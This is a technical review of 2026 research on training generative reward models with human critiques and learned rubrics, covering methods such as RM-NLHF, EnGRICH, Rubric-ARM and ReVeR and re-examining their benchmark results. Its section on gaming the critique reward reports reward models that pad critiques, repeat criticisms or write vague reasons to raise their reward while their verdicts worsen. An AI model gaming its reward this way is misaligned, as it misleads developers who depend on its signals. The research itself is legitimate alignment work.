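An outcome reward gives a generative reward model full credit for a correct verdict, even if its critique is poor. One remedy is to train the model to imitate human critiques, but this works badly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it in *EnGRICH* with 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer3 and tested the result on seven reward-model benchmarks. Imitation lowered Qwen3-4B's average score from 62.9 to 61.4 and raised Gemma3-12B's from 63.1 to 65.2. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone did better with both models (65.9 and 67.4), though it used five times as many pairs.

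The alternative is to let the model write its own critique and use the human one to grade it. The model receives an outcome reward for a correct verdict and an additional process reward if its critique makes the same points as the human one. Four methods from 2026 follow this design. They differ mainly in how they compare the two critiques and how they handle pairs that have only a label, which are the great majority.

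### What an outcome reward does to critiques

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models either with an outcome reward alone or with that reward plus credit for reasons that match human ones. Both versions earned almost the same reward for their verdicts during training, but they differed in rationale consistency, the share of human reasons that a model recovers. It fell from 0.25 before training to 0.21 with the outcome reward alone, and rose to 0.37 with the added credit. On creative writing, where a different group of annotators supplied the reasons, it fell from 0.24 to 0.17 with the outcome reward alone and rose to 0.25 with the added credit. The added credit therefore prevented a decline on unfamiliar material but brought little improvement.

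A language model also labelled faults in the individual reasons. Before training, 18% of the reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other. That share rose to 62% after training on verdicts alone. For the pasta pair, such a reason might be "Response A is detailed and friendly", which earns full reward if the verdict is right. Finding the wrong boiling point in Response B takes more checking and earns no extra reward. When reasons that matched the human critiques also earned reward, the share of one-sided praise fell to 0.05%.

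### Scoring a critique against a human one

Wang, Wang and colleagues call their method RM-NLHF, short for reward modeling from natural language human feedback. GPT-5 mini picks out the core arguments in the model's critique and in the human one, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice by themselves, and counts the matches. Precision is the share of the model's arguments that match, and recall is the share of the human's arguments that the model found. The similarity S is their F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The process reward is 1 if S exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the total is

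$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the critique. Suppose the human gave two core arguments and the model gave three. If two match, precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and S is 0.8, so the model earns 1 + λ. If only one matches, S is 0.4 and the model earns 1.

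Under the scoring instructions that Li and colleagues reprint, if the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, only that error counts as a human argument. The wrong boiling point in Response B would probably qualify. A critique that names it and one other core argument would then score 0.67 and pass, while one that names it and two others would score exactly 0.5 and fail, even if both additions are true.

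Wang, Liu and colleagues have the model list its reasons in order of importance and score the list by average precision:

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k \qquad\qquad R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

H is the number of human reasons, m_k is 1 if the model's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and P_k is the share of the model's first k reasons that match. If the human gave four reasons and the model's first, second and fourth reasons match three of them, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.69. If the same three reasons come third, fourth and fifth, the score is 0.36.

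Multiplying the two rewards makes this method stricter than RM-NLHF. A correct verdict whose reasons all differ from the human's earns 0, the same as a wrong verdict, whereas it would still earn 1 under RM-NLHF. Annotators seldom list every good reason, so a sound critique will sometimes earn 0.

R-Align, by Lai and colleagues, uses a coarser signal. Each critique passes or fails a check against a reference explanation, similar to the check they used to measure spurious correctness. A critique that narrowly fails therefore gets the same result as one that misses everything.

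The fourth method, EnGRICH, compares critiques with a list of points. For each pair of responses, a model called the rubric generator writes between one and five points that a good critique should make. A second model, the verifier, marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. Li and colleagues call the list a rubric, though it differs from the rubrics described earlier. A point such as "Response B gives the wrong boiling point" applies to critiques of this one pair and can't be used to check new responses. The score is

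$$\text{Keypoint-F1} = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. If a critique matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong, the score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. Leaving out the incorrect point would raise it to 0.75, and getting it right would raise it to 0.89, so a false statement costs more than silence. A correct verdict earns 1 plus half the Keypoint-F1, and a wrong one earns 0.

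Process rewards matter when all eight critiques of a pair reach the right verdict, because an outcome reward alone gives each of them 1 and GRPO has no differences to learn from. Under EnGRICH, critiques scoring 0.89 and 0.67 would earn 1.44 and 1.33, so training would still favour the better ones.

How strongly training favours good critiques depends on whether GRPO divides each reward's difference from the average by the group's spread. If four critiques earn 1.44 and four earn 1.33, each is only about 0.06 from the average. EnGRICH uses that difference unchanged, while RM-NLHF divides it by the spread. With this division, a group of eight correct verdicts, half of them with good critiques, produces as strong a signal as a group of eight verdicts, half of them wrong, whatever the value of λ. Errors by the model that compares critiques can therefore have a large effect on training. RM-NLHF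 uses GPT-5 mini for this comparison, which agreed with the researchers' marks on 86% of 49 critiques.

### Extending critiques to pairs without them

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs used to train RM-NLHF had human critiques. The simplest approach is to apply the process reward to those pairs and the outcome reward alone to the rest. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried this on HelpSteer3, using the critiques for half the pairs, and got worse results than with outcome rewards throughout. They attribute this to conflicting rewards, though it isn't obvious why the rewards would conflict, since GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. Li and colleagues ran a similar test, with process rewards on a fifth of the pairs, and found no harm. Compared with outcome rewards alone, the average score rose from 65.9 to 67.2 with Qwen3-4B and stayed at 67.4 with Gemma3-12B.

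RM-NLHF fills the gap with a model called MetaRM. It reads the prompt, the two responses and the critique, and predicts the total reward that a comparison with a human critique would have produced. Training on the pairs with human critiques minimises the squared error of this prediction. On other pairs, a correct verdict earns

$$R' = 1 + \max(0,\ \hat{R}_{\text{meta}} - 1)$$

so a prediction of 1.3 gives a reward of 1.3, and a prediction of 0.8 gives 1. A wrong verdict still earns nothing.

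The reward model's critiques change as it learns, so a fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore update the MetaRM at every training step with fresh critiques of the pairs that have a human reference. Updating raised average benchmark accuracy from 54.9% to 55.5% on one base model and from 62.7% to 63.6% on another. Training with an updated MetaRM and human critiques for only half of HelpSteer3 worked about as well as training with human critiques for all of it. The method therefore needs fewer human critiques, but the experiment did not test whether it also needs fewer labels.

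EnGRICH extends the points instead of the score. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, first converts the human comments on 12,000 pairs into reference rubrics, and the rubric generator learns to write similar ones from the prompt and responses alone. The generator then continues to learn while the reward model trains. Each rubric it writes scores the same eight critiques, and it earns

$$r = \text{average of } \log \sigma\big(q_i - q_j\big) \text{ over all pairs in which critique } i \text{ should rank above critique } j$$

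where q is the Keypoint-F1 that the new rubric gives a critique. The generator earns more the further its rubric places better critiques above worse ones. Critiques with right verdicts should always rank above those with wrong ones. On the 12,000 pairs with human comments, the reference rubric also ranks critiques whose verdicts are equally right or wrong.

On the other 48,000 pairs, only the label decides the ranking. A rubric could do well there by listing easy points in favour of the labelled winner, since critiques that chose that winner would match them. The instructions forbid stating an overall winner, and continued training on the human-derived rankings also discourages this shortcut. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check whether the generated points were true, and found that the generator's later training improved their accuracy. But a true point can still be trivial, and the check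 did not look for omissions.

EnGRICH also uses the rubric when all eight critiques reach the wrong verdict, where an outcome reward again provides no signal. The reward model receives one of its failed critiques, the rubric and the verifier's marks, but not the label, and writes a new critique. If the new verdict is right, the new critique replaces the failed one, and the model trains on it as if it had written it without this help. The rubric may still reveal the preferred response, since two points that criticise Response B strongly suggest that Response A won. A revision also counts as a success whenever its verdict is right, even if the rest of the critique is no better.

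### Results on reward-model benchmarks

Wang, Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.648 on seven benchmarks for their 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF model, against 0.616 for the same model trained without the process reward. The 0.648 is an error, because the seven accuracies printed beside it average 0.634. The 0.616 does match its seven accuracies, so the gain is 1.9 percentage points instead of 3.2. Accuracy still rose on every benchmark, by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

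The corrected average of 0.634 also weakens two other findings. Giving process credit to wrong verdicts as well led to an average of 0.628, a loss of 0.6 points rather than 2. Training MetaRM on the pairs without human critiques, using rough targets based on the labels, led to 0.633. The researchers took this as a sign that HelpSteer3's critiques alone were the better basis, but 0.633 and 0.634 are practically the same.

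Wang, Liu and colleagues report larger gains. Their two versions of each model differed only in the reward.

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome × rationale | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome × rationale | 87.1% | 82.0% |

One answer in each JudgeBench pair is objectively correct, so a model can't score well just by learning the preferences of HelpSteer3's annotators. The gains of 9.1 and 6.3 points on JudgeBench are decent evidence that rewarding the models for matching human reasons taught them to check answers more carefully. The larger model improved most on code, from 76.2% to 95.2%, but not at all on mathematics.

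Li and colleagues reran both methods to compare them with EnGRICH. The table shows average scores on their seven benchmarks, including scores for two of the versions with a component removed.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Method of Wang, Liu and colleagues | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH without process reward | 66.94 | 68.15 |
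| EnGRICH with rubric generator frozen after initial training | 66.24 | 66.68 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

In this rerun, RM-NLHF scored 0.3 points higher than outcome-only training on one base model and 0.2 points lower on the other. Differences this small are most likely noise. On HelpSteer3's validation pairs, for instance, outcome-only training on Qwen3-4B got only two more pairs right out of 1,264. The process reward improved every benchmark in the original experiment but had no clear effect here.

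The rerun differed from the original in its models and amount of training. The original started from models already trained to reason at length, while the rerun used Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-4B, the latter with its reasoning mode switched off. The rerun also used fewer pairs and made only one pass through 60,000 of them, whereas the original training processed about 300,000, counting repeats. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival method than their own. Still, in an early experiment by Wang, Wang and colleagues, the benefit of human critiques appeared after about 18,000 pairs, so the shorter training doesn't fully explain why the rerun found no benefit.

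The rerun is less fair to the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues, which needs a human rationale for every pair. Their method trained on only the 12,000 pairs that had one, while outcome-only training used all 60,000. On Qwen3-4B the two performed nearly equally well. Li and colleagues did not run outcome-only training on the same 12,000 pairs, so the result could mean that a pair with a rationale is worth about five with only a label, or that the other 48,000 labels added little.

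EnGRICH beat outcome-only training by about three points on both base models and scored higher on all seven benchmarks. Its critiques also matched the human reasons more often. On Gemma3-12B, 17% of its correct verdicts had critiques that failed the core-argument test, compared with 26% without the process reward. On Qwen3-4B, the figures were 28% and 34%.

### What the human comments and the teacher contribute

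EnGRICH's advantage could come from the human comments or from Qwen3.7-Max, the strong teacher model that turned them into rubrics. The teacher selects remarks from the comments and rewrites them as precise claims, but it could probably write good points about many of these pairs without the comments.

Li and colleagues used 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques while keeping all 60,000 labels. They report that benchmark scores, critique quality and rubric quality improved consistently with more critiques. But the teacher produced rubrics only from the available critiques, so removing them all also meant that the rubric generator and verifier started without learning from the teacher. Separating the two effects would require a run in which the teacher writes rubrics for the same 12,000 pairs without seeing the human comments.

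Some results limit how much of the gain can be credited to the teacher. Besides writing the reference rubrics, the teacher marked sample critiques to train the verifier, but adding more of these examples made the verifier only marginally more accurate. The researchers suggest that an untrained base model might work as the verifier. The table above gives stronger evidence. With the rubric generator frozen after its initial training, EnGRICH was barely better than outcome-only training on Qwen3-4B and worse on Gemma3-12B. The gain therefore depended on the generator's further training, during which the teacher wrote nothing new, although its stored rubrics were still used to rank critiques on the 12,000 pairs.

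Most of the pairs in that stage had only labels. Other methods train rubric generators on labels alone, so it is unclear how much of EnGRICH's gain required human comments. The frozen version doesn't isolate the effect of the comments, because freezing removed the further training on both the pairs with comments and the pairs with only labels.

### Effects on the policy

A reward model that gives better reasons should also train a better policy, and all three teams tested this. In the experiments with RM-NLHF and EnGRICH, the policy received rewards but not critiques, so better critiques could help only by improving the reward model's verdicts. The policy generated a group of responses to each prompt, and the reward model compared them in pairs in a tournament that eliminated a response after two losses. Each response's final rank determined its reward.

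Wang, Wang and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter policy with RM-NLHF and another with an outcome-only reward model. On Arena Hard, the first won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, averaged over four judges. All four favoured it, by 5 to 23 points. Its responses were also shorter, so its lead was not simply due to a preference for longer responses.

A separate test used the same reward models to pick the best of several answers to programming problems from HumanEval+. As the number of candidates grew from two to four to eight, the share of correct picks rose from 77% to 81% to 86% with RM-NLHF. With the outcome-only reward model, it fell from 76.3% to 75.8% to 75.0%, below the 77.1% that the policy achieved without selection. A larger set of candidates contains more wrong programs that look convincing, and the outcome-only model seems to have picked them more often. The test has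 only 164 problems, but it is some of the best evidence that training on reasons makes verdicts more robust.

Wang, Liu and colleagues' policies scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard when the reward models were trained with credit for their reasons, and 62.0% when they were not. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margins of error. The researchers suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a reward model misses if it does not check responses carefully.

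Li and colleagues used each reward model based on Gemma3-12B to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as length limits.

| Reward model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) | Arena Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Outcome reward only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
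| Method of Wang, Liu and colleagues | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

EnGRICH was the only reward model that didn't make the policy worse at following checkable instructions. The two older methods again performed much like outcome-only training, unlike in their original results. The reward models differ by only a few points, and the scores come without margins of error, so another team needs to confirm EnGRICH's lead.

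### How reward models game the critique reward

Wang, Wang and colleagues first scored critiques by recall, the share of the human's points that the model found. The reward model learned to make as many criticisms as possible, and its training reward rose while benchmark accuracy fell. If the human made two points and the model lists twenty, including both of the human's, recall is perfect. The F1 score prevents this padding because it also counts precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's. In the example, precision is 0.1, which lowers the score to 0.18.

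In the researchers' test on 49 critiques, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as scorer, recall was the most accurate measure, slightly ahead of the F1 score. Recall was still not a safe reward, because the test used ordinary critiques and training produced a kind it had not included.

The F1 score also failed when training went on long enough. The reward model began to repeat the same criticism, and its outputs became very long. Its process reward climbed, but its verdicts got worse. The researchers changed the scoring instructions so that GPT-5 mini first checks for repetition and gives repetitive critiques a score of zero.

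A reward model could also write one vague reason that fits many specific ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues prevent this in training with the same one-to-one matching they use to measure rationale consistency. They also give no credit for generic statements that don't refer to anything in the responses.

If critiques with wrong verdicts receive credit, the model can also earn process reward without judging well. All the reward formulas above give such critiques nothing. When Wang, Wang and colleagues removed the requirement of a correct verdict, similarity to human critiques at first rose as before, then stagnated or declined later in training. In the extreme case, Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, and the verdicts became entirely disconnected from them. When a label is wrong, however, the requirement denies reward to a sound critique that reaches the better verdict.

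Some of these defences have gaps, so a weak incentive to pad the list always remains. Average precision doesn't penalise extra reasons at the end of a list, and Wang, Liu and colleagues limited models to five reasons in testing but not in training. In the earlier example, the model's score would rise from 0.69 to 0.74 if it continued to a twentieth reason and that reason happened to match the fourth human point.

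Keypoint-F1 has a similar weakness. Its precision counts only points on the rubric, so a critique that matches all of them and adds ten false accusations still scores 1. Li and colleagues found that EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those from other methods, which suggests that padding was not a problem in their experiments. But they trained for only one pass through the data, and in RM-NLHF the repetition appeared late in training. They also state that neither the ranking reward nor a fixed verifier can guarantee that reward hacking won't occur.

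### Added training time

Comparing critiques slows training. For RM-NLHF's 7-billion-parameter model, Wang, Wang and colleagues measured 156 seconds per step with outcome rewards alone and 289 seconds with the comparisons and the MetaRM updates. Scoring critiques while the model was still writing others cut this to 196 seconds, 26% more than with outcome rewards alone. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the same arrangement increased the time per step by 17%, from 655 to 766 seconds. RM-NLHF also requires paid calls to GPT-5 mini.

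EnGRICH's verifier makes up to 32 checks for each pair, scoring eight critiques against each of four rubrics. Li and colleagues describe the method's total overhead as comparable to that of the other two methods, but their timing excludes the teacher's work and the initial training of the rubric generator and verifier. Once training ends, the reward model in both RM-NLHF and EnGRICH runs alone and uses about as much compute per judgement as one trained only on verdicts. None of these figures includes the time annotators spent writing critiques.

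## Rubrics learned from preference pairs

There are many labelled pairs but few human critiques. A language model can read a pair and its label and propose criteria that would explain the choice, without taking any annotator time. EnGRICH's generator did something similar, but its points applied only to critiques of a single pair. Several newer methods produce full rubrics that apply to any response to the prompt. They usually use two models, a generator that writes the rubric and a judge that applies it.

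### Contrasting the two responses

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) turns preference pairs into rubrics in two steps. First, GPT-4.1 mini reads the prompt, both responses and the label. It lists the prompt's explicit requirements as "hard rules", notes what makes the preferred response better, and rewrites each observation as a general "principle". Its instructions forbid any mention of particular facts, names or topics. For the pasta pair, "gives the boiling point at 2,000 metres" would break this rule, but "states the relevant facts accurately" would not. The rule stops the rubric from copying one answer's wording, but the judge then has to supply the correct boiling point itself.

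In the second step, a model compares the two responses using the rubric, without seeing which one was labeled as preferred. The researchers keep the rubric only if the model picks the preferred response. When a prompt has more than two ranked responses, the model must judge at least half of the pairs correctly (two of the three pairs if there are three responses), and only the correctly judged pairs stay in the training data.

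The resulting dataset covers about 35,700 prompts, from general chat to science and medicine. Many of the preference labels came from programs or reward models instead of people. For one set of instruction-following prompts, the preferred response was the one that passed programmed checks. For the science and medical prompts, Liu and colleagues had two existing reward models rank the responses, so a rubric written for a medical pair explains those models' ranking.

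A generator then learns to write these rubrics from the prompt alone, and a judge learns to use them to compare responses. Liu and colleagues call the combination Rubric-RM. In one test, a user asked for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other reward models chose the richer description, which exceeded the limit. Rubric-RM listed the limit as a hard rule, checked it first and chose the shorter response.

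*CDRRM* (2026) uses a similar contrast with much less data. It trains the generator and the judge on 3,000 examples each, and reports an average of 88.3 on three benchmarks for a 14-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 83.5, though it was trained on different data. Jia and colleagues' *Open Rubric System* (2026), or OpenRS, adapts the rubric to each pair, so the criteria for a response may change depending on which response it is compared with.

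### Rewarding rubrics that recover the label

Rubric-RM only imitates rubrics and verdicts that other models wrote. Rubric-ARM, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, adds reinforcement learning on the general-domain pairs from OpenRubrics. The generator and the judge take turns:

1. With the generator fixed, the judge earns a reward for matching the label, plus a format reward for addressing every criterion before deciding.
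2. With the judge fixed, the generator earns 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the preferred response and 0 otherwise.

The generator sees only the prompt, so it can't tailor the criteria to the two responses. Xu and colleagues train the judge before the generator because a good rubric often earns no reward when the judge is weak. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy on ten benchmarks from 74.8% to 72.4%. Nearly three quarters of that loss came from one benchmark on precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. The reversed version did better on four of the others, so the order may matter less than it appears from the average.

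Rubric-ARM's judge compares two responses and can't score one by itself. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, use pairs only for training and give each response its own score:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(p_k^{\text{true}} - p_k^{\text{false}})}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and the two probabilities are the ones the judge assigns to "true" and "false" when deciding whether the response meets it. If the judge gives "true" a probability of 0.95 for one response and 0.7 for another, their scores on that criterion are 0.9 and 0.4, whereas yes-or-no verdicts would score them the same.

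To train the judge, Jiang and colleagues have it score each response several times. The judge gets a reward of 1 for each score of the preferred response that is above the rejected response's average, and for each score of the rejected response that is below the preferred response's average. Suppose the preferred response gets 0.8 and 0.3, and the rejected one 0.6 and 0.2. The averages are 0.55 and 0.4, so the judge is rewarded for the 0.8 and the 0.2 but not for the other two scores. The generator gets a reward of 1 when the preferred response scores higher under its rubric, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics. This stage needs only pairwise labels, but the preparation for it used rubrics from OpenRubrics and verdicts on each criterion from GPT-5 mini.

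The probabilities broke ties clearly better than random numbers on one test of instruction following but not on another. On InfoBench, they resolved 98 of 140 ties correctly, compared with 63 for random numbers. On IFBench, they resolved 68 of 115, compared with 67. Jiang and colleagues also emphasise that the probabilities preserved far more of the originally correct verdicts than random numbers did. But their control replaced all the probabilities with random numbers. A fairer control would have broken only the ties at random.

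The three teams used the same ten benchmarks, which mostly test chat and instruction following. The table gives average accuracy.

| Reward model | Size (billion parameters) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, prompted to write a rubric and judge | 8 | 58.9% |
| RM-R1, best version of this size | 7 | 61.7% |
| RUBRIC-ARROW before reinforcement learning | 8 | 69.3% |
| Rubric-RM | 8 | 70.1% |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 8 | 73.1% |
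| RM-R1, best version of this size | 32 | 74.0% |
| Rubric-ARM | 8 | 74.8% |

Jiang and colleagues' comparison leaves out Rubric-ARM, which scored 1.7 points higher than their method, RUBRIC-ARROW. But RUBRIC-ARROW's standalone scores are easier to use as rewards, which may justify a small loss in accuracy.

Liu and colleagues report that Rubric-RM scores 8.4 points higher than the smaller RM-R1. That lead doesn't measure the value of rubrics, because RM-R1 learned from different pairs and also writes rubrics for chat prompts. The comparison with untrained Qwen3 doesn't measure it either, since training on the pairs would probably help even without rubrics. A fair baseline would start from the same Qwen3 model and use reinforcement learning on the same pairs to predict verdicts without a rubric. None of the three papers includes this baseline in its main results. The gains from reinforcement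 learning, 3.8 points for RUBRIC-ARROW and 4.7 for Rubric-ARM over Rubric-RM, are easier to interpret, but they show the benefit of further training on labels, not of having criteria.

### Judges that can reject a rubric

*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) includes the missing baseline, a judge with no rubric. It first measures how much bad rubrics lower a judge's accuracy, using 300 hard pairs from RM-Bench. A judge based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 had rated highly, and 49.3% with rubrics it had rated poorly. GPT-5's ratings partly reflected how well a rubric separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so some of the gap between high-rated and low-rated rubrics was bound to appear. Still, the drop from 61.0% to 49.3% shows that a bad rubric can make a judge get pairs wrong that it would have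 judged correctly without one.

C2 therefore trains the generator to write helpful rubrics and the judge to recognise misleading ones. The generator reads the prompt and both responses, but not the label. To find out whether a rubric r helps, Kawabata and Sugawara calculate the judge's margin with and without it:

$$m(r) = \log p(\text{preferred} \mid r) - \log p(\text{rejected} \mid r)$$

A rubric is helpful if it makes the margin positive and larger than it was without a rubric, and misleading if it makes the margin negative and smaller. Suppose the judge gives the preferred response a probability of 0.6 without a rubric, for a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 increases the margin to 1.39 and is helpful, while one that lowers it to 0.3 reduces the margin to −0.85 and is misleading. A rubric that lowers the probability to 0.55 is neither, because the margin shrinks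 but the judge still picks the right response.

For each preference pair, the researchers sample 16 rubrics and keep the most helpful and the most misleading. They use DPO to train the generator to favor the helpful rubric over the misleading one. They train the judge with GRPO, giving it separate rewards of +1 or −1 for following the format, choosing the preferred response, and correctly classifying the rubric as helpful or misleading. In use, if the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, it compares the responses again without the rubric.

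The baseline was a reward model trained with GRPO to reason in writing about the same 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, without rubrics. On four benchmarks, C2 raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 58.3% with a Tulu 3 model and from 74.7% to 78.5% with Qwen3. These gains of three to four points are a more believable estimate of what rubrics add than the 8.4 points reported for Rubric-RM. The comparison still favours C2 somewhat, because the synthetic rubrics gave it nearly three times as many training examples from the same pairs.

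C2 also uses about 2.5 times as many tokens per judgement as the baseline. When the baseline used the same number of tokens to take a majority vote over more attempts, C2 still led by two to three points on RewardBench. Leaving misleading rubrics out of training lowered accuracy more than removing either the trained generator or the trained judge. With Qwen3, leaving them out lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 83.5% to 80.7%.

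Rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B raised the Tulu baseline's accuracy to 70.4%, far above the 58.3% that C2 reached with its learned rubrics. A strong model given both responses can write criteria that favour the better one, much as GPT-4 Turbo's critiques conveyed its assessment to the reward models of Ye and colleagues. The gain may therefore come from the larger model's judgement rather than the rubric format.

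### From predicting a label to explaining it

All of these methods count a rubric as good if it leads a judge to the preferred response. It is tempting to conclude that such a rubric states why the response was preferred, and that it is a good standard for new responses. The conclusion requires three premises:

1. The judge's verdict came from the rubric and not from the judge's own opinion.
2. No rubric with different criteria would recover the labels equally well.
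3. The reason behind the labels was a good one.

The earlier rubric for the pasta question (5 points for the longer cooking time, 3 for the lower boiling point, 1 for advice) gives Response A 9 points and Response B none, so it recovers the label. A second rubric, with 5 points for writing several sentences, 3 for a warm tone and 1 for mentioning the user's move, gives the same scores. If the judge followed them, both rubrics would pass the filter in OpenRubrics and earn the generator full reward in Rubric-ARM.

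The two rubrics disagree on new responses. Suppose one response is just "Yes, because water boils at about 93 °C there", and another congratulates the user at length before wrongly answering no. The first rubric gives the short response 8 points and the long one 0, while the second gives them 0 and 9. A real generator is unlikely to write "is longer", but it might well write "gives a thorough explanation", which a judge could apply as a preference for length.

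The first premise is doubtful because a judge may pick the better response without the rubric's help. If it picks the preferred response 70% of the time without a rubric, a rubric that has no effect on its verdicts will pass the filter about 70% of the time. This is a realistic concern, since Kawabata and Sugawara found that most rubrics sampled from an untrained generator barely changed the judge's confidence. Their margin deals with the problem by comparing verdicts with and without the rubric. The margin doesn't address the second premise, because the rubric that rewards length would also raise the judge's confidence in A.

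Testing a rubric on more pairs would help with the second premise. OpenRubrics tests each rubric on the same responses that its writer used, so the filter can't detect criteria that fit only those responses. The generator in Rubric-ARM has to do well across many pairs without seeing the responses, which discourages criteria that work for only one pair. But the generator can still learn any pattern found throughout the dataset.

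Suppose a criterion that favours longer responses picks the preferred one in 65% of pairs. A criterion for accuracy scores the two responses differently in 60% of pairs and picks the preferred one in 95% of those. If ties get no reward, the accuracy criterion is rewarded on 57% of pairs and the length criterion on 65%. Reinforcement learning would therefore favour the length criterion, even though the accuracy criterion is almost always right when it distinguishes the responses.

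Biased labels make the third premise false. If annotators chose longer answers for their length, a rubric that rewards length would correctly explain their choices but be a bad standard for judging answers. A rubric that rewards thoroughness would sound better and could recover the labels just as well, but it would misstate why annotators chose those answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may retain biases from the models and datasets used to produce them.

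*PReMISE* (2026) likewise notes that accuracy doesn't show how a rubric achieves it, and proposes further checks. One compares the share of criteria that apply to prompts in the rubric's source dataset with the share that apply to prompts in another preference dataset. If the shares are 60% and 35%, the 25-point gap suggests that the criteria reflect something specific to the source. This check can reveal criteria that won't transfer, but not a bias towards length, since a length criterion applies to nearly every prompt.

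### Criteria written from the task alone

Hiding the responses from whoever writes the rubric is one way to keep them from shaping the criteria. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) does this with a method called ReVeR. Liu and Wang also helped build OpenRubrics, Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW, the methods they criticize.

Liu and Wang first give a teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only the prompt. The model identifies what the user wants, which requirements are binding and how a response could seem relevant but still fail, and writes a rubric of hard rules and principles. It then scores each response without seeing the other response or the preference label. Liu and Wang keep only the examples where the preferred response scored higher. They train two 4-billion-parameter models on these examples, one to write rubrics and the other to judge.

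The judge gives each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle a whole number from 0 to 100. If a response meets n hard rules and its average score on the principles is a, the total is

$$S = n + \frac{a}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so the principles affect the ranking only among responses that meet the same number of hard rules. A response that meets three rules and averages 20 on the principles scores 3.2, while one that meets two rules and averages 100 scores 2.99.

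ReVeR's judge can also run short Python programs to check requirements such as word limits. In one example, the prompt asked for at least 15 occurrences of the letter p, and the two responses had 16 and 13. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM wrote the same hard rule, but Rubric-ARM's judge, which could only read the text, chose the wrong response every time. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and was right in all six attempts.

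Labels still influence ReVeR through the filter. Of 41,388 pairs, 73.2% passed, and in about 20% the teacher scored the rejected response higher. The filter discards all of the pairs in that 20%. In some of them the teacher was surely mistaken, but in others a sensible reading of the task may not have supported the label.

Liu and Wang also trained a version in which the rubric generator first learned from the teacher, then earned a reward whenever the fixed judge scored the preferred response higher. The reward step used pairs from HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3. Both versions use the same judge, so comparing them shows how rewarding the generator for recovering the preference labels changes its rubrics.

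### Comparison with expert rubrics

RubricBench provides rubrics that experts wrote from the prompt alone. Liu and Wang used its matching procedure on 419 chat prompts and 123 instruction-following prompts to identify generated criteria that mean the same as an expert's. Precision is the share of generated criteria that match an expert's, and recall is the share of expert criteria that have a generated match. They also trained policies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each reward model. The policy columns show average scores across four benchmarks, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 53.9 before this training.

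| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Expert match (F1), chat | Expert match (F1), instructions | Policy score, DPO | Policy score, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM (8B) | 63.9% | 22.8 | 32.2 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM (8B) | 66.3% | 23.6 | 34.9 | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR (4B) | 68.1% | 32.1 | 46.3 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR with generator reinforcement learning (4B) | 69.1% | 27.0 | 38.1 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

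Even the rubrics closest to the experts' differ a lot from them. The first version of ReVeR found only 31% of the expert criteria for chat and 47% for instruction following. Some of the difference may be harmless, since two careful experts would also write different lists. The comparison measures only resemblance, because no judge applied the rubrics, and it doesn't show that expert rubrics would lead to better verdicts.

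ReVeR's rubrics match the experts' better than those from Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, which is some evidence in favor of writing criteria from the task. But the methods also differ in their teachers and base models. OpenRubrics, which supplied training data for the other two, banned topic-specific criteria, and this alone could make its rubrics less like an expert's.

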